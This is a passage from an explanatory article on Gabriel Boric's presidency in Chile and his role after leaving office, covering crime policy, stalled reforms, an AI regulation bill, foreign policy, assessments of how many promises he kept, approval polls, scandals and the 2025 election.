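Boric changed his position most clearly on crime and public order. Piñera had sent soldiers to parts of southern Chile in 2021 under a state of emergency, after years of arson and armed attacks linked to land disputes with Mapuche groups. Boric had opposed this. He let the emergency lapse in March 2022 and tried to start talks, but gunfire stopped Siches's convoy on a visit to a Mapuche community. He sent the soldiers back in May and kept renewing the emergency after that.

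The area had 471 violent incidents in 2021 and 415 in 2022. Bertelsmann Stiftung cites official reports of a fall of about 45% in each of the next two years, which would mean roughly 125 in 2024. The timing fits the government's case for keeping the troops, but police work and prosecutions changed in the same years, so the troops' separate effect is unclear. Some violence continued, including an attack in 2024 that killed three police officers.

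Elsewhere, the concern was organised crime. After several police officers were killed in early 2023, Congress passed the Naín-Retamal law, named after two murdered officers. It increased penalties for attacking police and made it easier for officers who use their weapons to claim self-defence. Boric signed it even though many Frente Amplio deputies had voted against it because they feared impunity for police abuse, a central complaint of the 2019 protests.

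He also created a separate ministry of public security, which opened on 1 April 2025 after successive governments and Congresses had discussed the idea for 18 years. The Secretaría General de la Presidencia counted 364 laws published between his inauguration and late January 2026, of which 78 concerned security. This count does not measure the laws' effect, and only 125 of the 364 began as bills from his government.

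Chile's homicide rate rose from about 4.6 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 6.7 in 2022, then fell to 6.3 in 2023 and 6.0 in 2024. The number of homicides fell again in the first half of 2025. Both Boric and his opponents could use these figures, because the rate fell steadily after his first year but in 2024 was still well above the one he inherited. The rise in 2022 came too early to blame mainly on his policies, though his government was slow to respond to it.

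### What stayed on paper

Boric left office without replacing the state-guaranteed student loan (CAE), a reform that had helped bring him into politics. Under his bill, the state would have paid students' tuition and graduates would have contributed a share of their income afterwards. Canales and Gálvez describe persistent objections from university heads, legislators and education experts. Raúl Figueroa, Piñera's former education minister, argued that the plan would hurt universities, unbalance the budget and make some future graduates pay more than they would under the loan. The bill was still in Congress at the beginning of 2026.

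Boric wanted a universal health fund that would put everyone in one public scheme, with private insurers offering only extra cover. In 2025 the health ministry confirmed that it had dropped the plan in favour of several smaller bills. Congress had by then passed emergency legislation to stop the private insurers from collapsing, which left them stronger than he had intended.

The planned development bank became a more modest investment agency, which the Chamber approved but the Senate did not. The universal nursery care bill was also pending when Boric left office. Congress approved it in November 2026, and Kast acknowledged his predecessors' work on it, according to El Mostrador's *Kast celebra avances legislativos en cadena nacional* (2026).

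Boric got part of what he wanted on lithium, a metal used in batteries. He lacked the votes to create a national lithium company, so he had Codelco, the state copper company, form a joint venture with SQM, a private company also known as Soquimich. The state holds just over half the shares, but SQM runs the operation until 2030 and Codelco takes over in 2031. Many on the left disliked the choice of partner because the dictatorship had privatised SQM and Pinochet's former son-in-law, Julio Ponce Lerou, still held about a third of it. The company had also been at the centre of a scandal over illegal political financing. Rivera-Urrutia defends the deal on the practical grounds that the state lacked SQM's technical knowledge and contacts in the lithium market.

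### Technology and foreign policy

In May 2024 the government sent Congress a bill to regulate artificial intelligence, modelled on the European Union's law. It sorts systems into four levels of risk and imposes more duties on those that could do more harm, such as systems used in education, employment, health and policing. It would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. The bill reached the Senate, but Kast's science minister called it incongruous and promised a complete replacement inspired by the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The replacement had not arrived by November 2026, when a Senate committee unanimously approved Boric's bill in principle and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for the government and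 senators to propose changes. The full Senate had yet to vote, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). A data protection law passed under Boric in 2024, but a bill backed by another committee would delay its start by a year, to December 2027, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

In foreign policy, Boric was best known for insisting that the left judge human rights abuses by one standard. At Columbia University in September 2022, he said it angered him when people on the left condemned abuses elsewhere but would not talk about Venezuela or Nicaragua. He generally kept to that standard in office. In 2023 he publicly disagreed with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had played down the abuses in Venezuela as a "narrative". The next year he refused to recognise Nicolás Maduro's claim to have won re-election, and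 Venezuela expelled Chile's diplomats. He also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and recalled Chile's ambassador to Israel over the war in Gaza. His position on Venezuela put him at odds with many Communists, whose party was part of his government.

He was less firm on trade. Before joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, his government tried to persuade the other members to drop the clauses that let foreign investors sue states. New Zealand, Mexico and Malaysia were willing, but Japan and Canada refused, and Chile stopped pressing after Boric changed his foreign minister in 2023. Phenomenal World also criticises him for accepting the White House's terms on tariffs in 2025 instead of organising a joint Latin American response. Chile did better with the European Union, which let it keep preferential prices for lithium sold to manufacturers in Chile.

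## How has his presidency been judged, and what has he done since?

Two studies differ widely on how much of his programme Boric carried out. Ciudadanía Inteligente, a Chilean group that monitors politicians' promises, put average progress at 38% in *Del Dicho Al Hecho 2025* (2025). Rumbo Colectivo, a think tank on Boric's side of politics, found that his government had fully met 61.7% of its commitments. Both figures can be right because they measure different things at different times.

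### Counting promises

Ciudadanía Inteligente assessed only the 216 promises that needed a law. It scored each one at 0, 40, 70, 90 or 100% according to its progress and averaged the scores. By 10 March 2025, a year before Boric left office, 45 promises were complete and 105 had a score of zero. A promise could get a partial score without being on its way to becoming law. The wealth tax got 40%, although the Chamber of Deputies had refused two years earlier to consider the tax bill that contained it.

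Rumbo Colectivo counted 702 measures, including many that ministers could carry out without Congress. It found that 61.7% were fully met by the end of Boric's term, giving no credit for partial progress. Another 71, about 10%, had not started. *Más allá de la metáfora* (Castillo, Ahumada and colleagues, 2026), the think tank's first study of José Antonio Kast's promises, gives the 61.7% figure and the results of earlier editions.

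The results are easier to compare if both count only what was complete:

| Study | What it counted | When | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ciudadanía Inteligente | 216 promises that needed a law | March 2025 | 21% |
| Rumbo Colectivo | 702 measures of all kinds | 2025 edition | 43% |
| Rumbo Colectivo | The same 702 measures | End of term | 62% |

The final year therefore accounts for 19 points of the difference. Administrative measures explain some of the rest, because they are easier to complete. Halfway through the term, Rumbo Colectivo found 31.1% of them met, compared with 24.7% of the legislative ones. That gap is too small to explain the whole difference between the two studies in 2025, so the studies probably also divided the programme differently or applied different standards.

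Pensions show how much a promise's score depends on its wording. Congress passed the pension reform six weeks before Ciudadanía Inteligente closed its study. But Boric had promised a system without AFPs and the reform kept them, so this promise scored 0%. A related promise, to take account of unpaid care work and treat men and women alike when calculating pensions, scored 90%. A pensioner who now receives more money might reasonably think Boric had kept his word, but someone who had marched against the AFPs would not.

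Neither study weights promises by importance. In Ciudadanía Inteligente's average, proper contracts for women footballers, which Boric delivered, count as much as replacing the pension system. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it is hard to rank promises objectively.

The averages are more useful for comparing governments. After three years, Sebastián Piñera's second government had reached 37% on Ciudadanía Inteligente's scale and Michelle Bachelet's second government 47%. Boric had completed 45 promises, more than Piñera's 30 but fewer than Bachelet's 55. Bachelet had a majority in both chambers, so Boric's result looks fairly ordinary for a president without one.

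IdeaPaís, a social-Christian think tank, used a third list for its final report on the 2022–2026 term. According to Castillo and colleagues, IdeaPaís tracks the commitments a president makes to Congress throughout the term instead of the campaign programme. This is a better test of whether Boric kept the promises he made in office, but a worse test of whether he kept to what people had voted for, since a president can do well by promising less each year.

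### A steady third of the country

Boric left office with 34% approval and 58% disapproval, according to a poll that the research firm Criteria (2026) took from 3 to 5 March. Criteria surveyed 814 adults from an opt-in online panel, using quotas and weighting the answers by region, sex, age and social class. Because the sample was not random, differences of a few points mean little.

Boric's approval rating was unusually stable. It started at 42% in March 2022 and then stayed between 26% and 39% for the rest of his term. Piñera's rating in the same polling series had been far lower, at 7% in November 2020 and 17% in February 2022, shortly before he handed over to Boric.

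Yet Boric came last when Criteria asked people to grade every president since 1990 on the scale used in Chilean schools, which runs from 1 to 7, with 4 as a pass. He got 3.4, while Piñera came first with 5.2 and the other four got between 3.9 and 4.3.

Approval ratings measure how people feel about a president still in office, while the marks are for a whole presidency, sometimes given decades later, and many younger respondents cannot remember the earliest ones. Piñera's death in a helicopter accident in 2024 must have softened opinions of him, and people can now compare him with his successor. A president who divides the country also does badly in an average, because opponents who give him a 1 pull it down sharply. Boric could keep the support of a third of Chileans and still come last. His low mark is evidence of how unpopular he was in March 2026, but Piñera's recovery is a good reason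 not to treat it as a lasting judgement.

Boric's government received failing marks on every subject in the poll. It did best on pensions, with 3.7, and worst on immigration and crime, with 2.8 and 2.7. Its mark for inflation had risen from 2.9 in early 2023 to 3.6. Its mark for crime had hardly changed over the same period, even though the homicide rate had been falling.

### What the compromises amounted to

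In the most sympathetic academic account, Rivera-Urrutia sees a government that learned to build majorities. The best evidence is the pension law, since two more experienced presidents had failed to pass one. Castillo and colleagues report that the government made its most significant legislative progress in Boric's last year, when a government normally has less influence over Congress. This is what one would expect if his ministers were getting better at negotiating.

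The right-wing UDI party argues that events forced Boric into policies his own side had opposed. Examples include sending soldiers back to the south, signing a law protecting police officers who use their weapons, keeping the AFPs and speeding up investment permits. Ciudadanía Inteligente found the fastest progress in his third year in public security, which rose from 45% to 60%.

Many on the left accept much of that description and consider it a failure. The Frente Amplio, which became a single party in 2024, held its first ideological congress in June 2026. In the meetings beforehand, members criticised leaders who had served in Boric's government for moving away from social movements, among other things, according to *El incómodo debate que se tomó el Frente Amplio* (Quezada, 2026). The promises that scored zero in March 2025 support their complaint. They included a national lithium company,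 legal abortion on request and the recognition of Chile as a plurinational state, all of which had set Boric apart from the old centre-left.

The UDI's argument goes too far. A government that had simply adopted the right's programme would not have passed a mining royalty or put part of employers' new pension contributions into social insurance. Rivera-Urrutia is more convincing on the laws, because without compromise Boric would usually have passed no law at all. The left has a stronger case on decisions such as the choice of SQM as the state's lithium partner, where he had more freedom and cannot put all the blame on Congress.

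### Three scandals

The Frente Amplio had presented itself as more honest than the parties it wanted to replace. In August 2022 Giorgio Jackson, then a minister, said his generation had a different scale of values from the one before it. He later apologised, but opponents quoted the remark for years.

In June 2023 the press revealed that the housing ministry's office in Antofagasta had given Democracia Viva, a small foundation, contracts worth 426 million pesos for work in informal settlements. The foundation's head was the partner of Catalina Pérez, a deputy from Jackson's party, Democratic Revolution. The official who ran the ministry's office belonged to the same party and had worked for her. Prosecutors then began investigating payments to many other foundations, including some made by regional governments.

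Boric said the investigation should go ahead whoever it affected. He also appointed a commission to propose stricter rules for public money given to private foundations. Jackson, who was not accused of taking part in the Antofagasta contracts, left the cabinet in August 2023 as the opposition moved to impeach him.

The second scandal concerned Manuel Monsalve, the deputy interior minister responsible for fighting crime. A woman who worked for him accused him of rape, which he denies. Boric learned of the complaint on 15 October 2024, but Monsalve did not resign until 17 October, after a newspaper published the story. Critics asked why a government that called itself feminist had left him in office for two days. The day after the resignation, Boric took questions from reporters for almost an hour and defended the delay, saying he had wanted more information before acting.

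The third was an avoidable legal mistake. The government agreed to buy the Santiago house of Salvador Allende, the Socialist president overthrown in 1973, and turn it into a museum. The house's owners included Allende's daughter Isabel, a senator, and his granddaughter Maya Fernández, Boric's defence minister. The constitution bars ministers and members of Congress from making contracts with the state.

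The government abandoned the purchase in January 2025 and admitted it had made an error. Fernández resigned in March, and in April the Constitutional Court removed Isabel Allende from the Senate. A company has since bought the house.

The Democracia Viva case did the most damage to the Frente Amplio's reputation, because it involved party members and public money. The other two cases raised doubts about how well the president's office worked. None of the three pushed Boric's approval outside its usual range in Criteria's poll, so they probably did more to confirm his opponents' views than to drive away his supporters.

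### Losing to Kast

Chilean presidents cannot serve two terms in a row, so Boric could not stand in 2025. Jeannette Jara, a Communist, won the left's primary in June with about 60% of the vote. As Boric's labour minister, she had negotiated the pension reform and the 40-hour week. Carolina Tohá, his former interior minister, came second, and Gonzalo Winter of Boric's own party, the Frente Amplio, got only about 9%.

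Jara narrowly came first in the opening round in November, with about 27%, but most of the other votes went to candidates on the right or to the populist Franco Parisi. On 14 December Kast won the run-off with about 58% to Jara's 42%.

The 2025 presidential election was Chile's first with both automatic registration and compulsory voting, and turnout rose from about 56% in 2021 to roughly 85%. Jara won about 5.2 million votes, some 600,000 more than Boric had in 2021. Kast's total rose from 3.65 million to about 7.25 million, a gain about six times as large as the left's.

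These totals cannot show how many of Kast's new votes came from people who stayed home in 2021 and how many came from former Boric voters. But unless a very large number of people changed sides, the new voters must have favoured him heavily. They are not necessarily loyal to the right. In 2023, also under compulsory voting, Chileans rejected a constitution that Kast's Republicans had helped write, a year after rejecting the left's. Many people who vote only because it is compulsory seem to vote against whoever is in charge.

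The handover was bad-tempered. In February 2026 the United States revoked the visas of three Chilean officials over a planned submarine cable between Chile and China. Boric said he had told Kast about the matter beforehand. Kast denied that Boric had informed him properly, and in early March he broke off the handover meetings.

In Criteria's poll that week, 39% thought Boric had not told the whole truth about the cable, 29% thought the same of Kast and 32% believed neither man. Most people sided with their own camp. In the political centre, 33% doubted Kast and 27% doubted Boric, but the largest group believed neither.

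### Back in opposition

Boric at first planned to stay out of day-to-day politics. For a while he criticized the new government only over the CAE student loan, according to Tralma's *El cambio de diseño de Boric* (2026). On 9 July he returned to the presidential palace for the 200th anniversary of Chile's presidency and said that he and Kast were rivals in ideas but that Chile united them. Kast replied in the same spirit, according to El Mostrador's *Boric vuelve a La Moneda con mensaje a Kast* (2026).

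The truce lasted about a month. On 11 August Boric spoke at the launch of *La Resaca* ("The Hangover"), a book by the sociologist Eugenio Tironi about his government and the start of Kast's. He spoke for 45 minutes, though the organisers had asked for 15. He described Kast's government as "ultra-right", but spent much of the speech on his own mistakes.

In *Boric desclasifica el triunvirato con Vallejo y Tohá durante su gobierno*, Monrroy (2026) reported that Boric said the 2021 congressional elections should have warned him that the country was moving away from the left. Boric accepted responsibility for not having made security a priority when he took office, although people had been worried about it for years. He also thought his government should have taken a much firmer position of its own when the Constitutional Convention began to lose public support, but he refused to call the process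 a failure.

Boric also took the blame for his first cabinet. He would now include more people with experience of running the state, according to Cooperativa's *Boric admite error en diseño de su primer gabinete* (2026). He repeated his regret over the pension withdrawals and criticised the way his side had used impeachments against Piñera's government. He argued that the left should not use methods it condemned in its opponents. T13's *Boric hace autocrítica de su Gobierno* (2026) reported that he called for a "hard" but coherent opposition.

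On crime, Boric defended his policies but said that the left had not been credible. According to CNN Chile's *Boric admite errores de su Gobierno*, he wanted the left to treat security as a right and accept that the state must sometimes use force. The low mark for crime in Criteria's poll fits this explanation, but the explanation understates his government's responsibility, because people had reason to doubt a president who had not made crime a priority when he took office.

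He was less willing to accept that others had rescued his presidency. He denied that Tohá had "saved the furniture" when she became interior minister after the 2022 referendum. He also called it a lie that the government had waited for that vote to start governing, an idea he attributed to Jackson. The dates partly support him, since the tax bill went to Congress in July 2022, two months before the referendum, but the pension bill followed two months after it.

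Artaza (2026), in *Boric sale a la cancha*, reports that Boric's words on his return made his former allies in the centre-left parties of Democratic Socialism uncomfortable. Artaza attributes Boric's activity partly to a lack of leadership in the opposition, and quotes a former minister who thought that none of its parties was good enough. Boric may be right about that gap, but a former president who fills it makes it harder for new leaders to emerge.

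By December he was spending less time on past errors and more on what the left should offer. On 5 December he told a meeting of progressive mayors and councils that stirring up anger with the government was too easy, and that the opposition's main duty was to offer an alternative. He suggested new security policies, better public spaces, more jobs and a debate about taxing large fortunes. He wanted parties to do voluntary work in local areas between elections, and said he should have met mayors every week as president. CNN Chile's *Boric insta a la oposición a no alimentar el descontento* also reported that he criticised Kast for ending funds for community care centres. Three days earlier, in BioBioChile's *No logramos ser suficientemente creíbles* (2026), he had again blamed the defeat by Kast on a lack of credibility.

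### Will he run again?

Boric can run for president again in 2029, when he will be 43. In an interview with the journalist Jon Lee Anderson in Wales, he said he could be a candidate if the decision came out of a collective discussion (T13's *Boric en entrevista con Jon Lee Anderson* (2026)). In the same interview, he criticised the left for neglecting security and migration and for how it had treated the police.

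*Progresismo destaca su “liderazgo” y derecha lo acusa de “radical”* (Aranda, 2026) reports that the Frente Amplio was the most enthusiastic about the idea, and that people in the party were glad he had not ruled it out. Their enthusiasm is understandable, given how few votes the party's own candidate had won in the 2025 primary. By September, the profile *Who Is Gabriel Boric?* (Santos, 2026) mentioned both a new foundation and a possible campaign in 2029.

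In October he sounded more cautious. Bachelet invited the leaders of the opposition parties to breakfast on 15 October, and Boric joined them at her request. According to Cooperativa, he told reporters that he was not thinking about any candidacy and that this was not his role. He said his side had lost the last election badly and it made no sense to plan for one more than three years away.

The Clinic covered the same meeting under a very different headline, *Boric y Bachelet ratifican disposición a una eventual candidatura presidencial*. Palacios (2026) reported that both former presidents were still willing to run if it came to that. The two accounts can be reconciled because Boric had said only that he was not considering a campaign now, not that he would stay out of the race.
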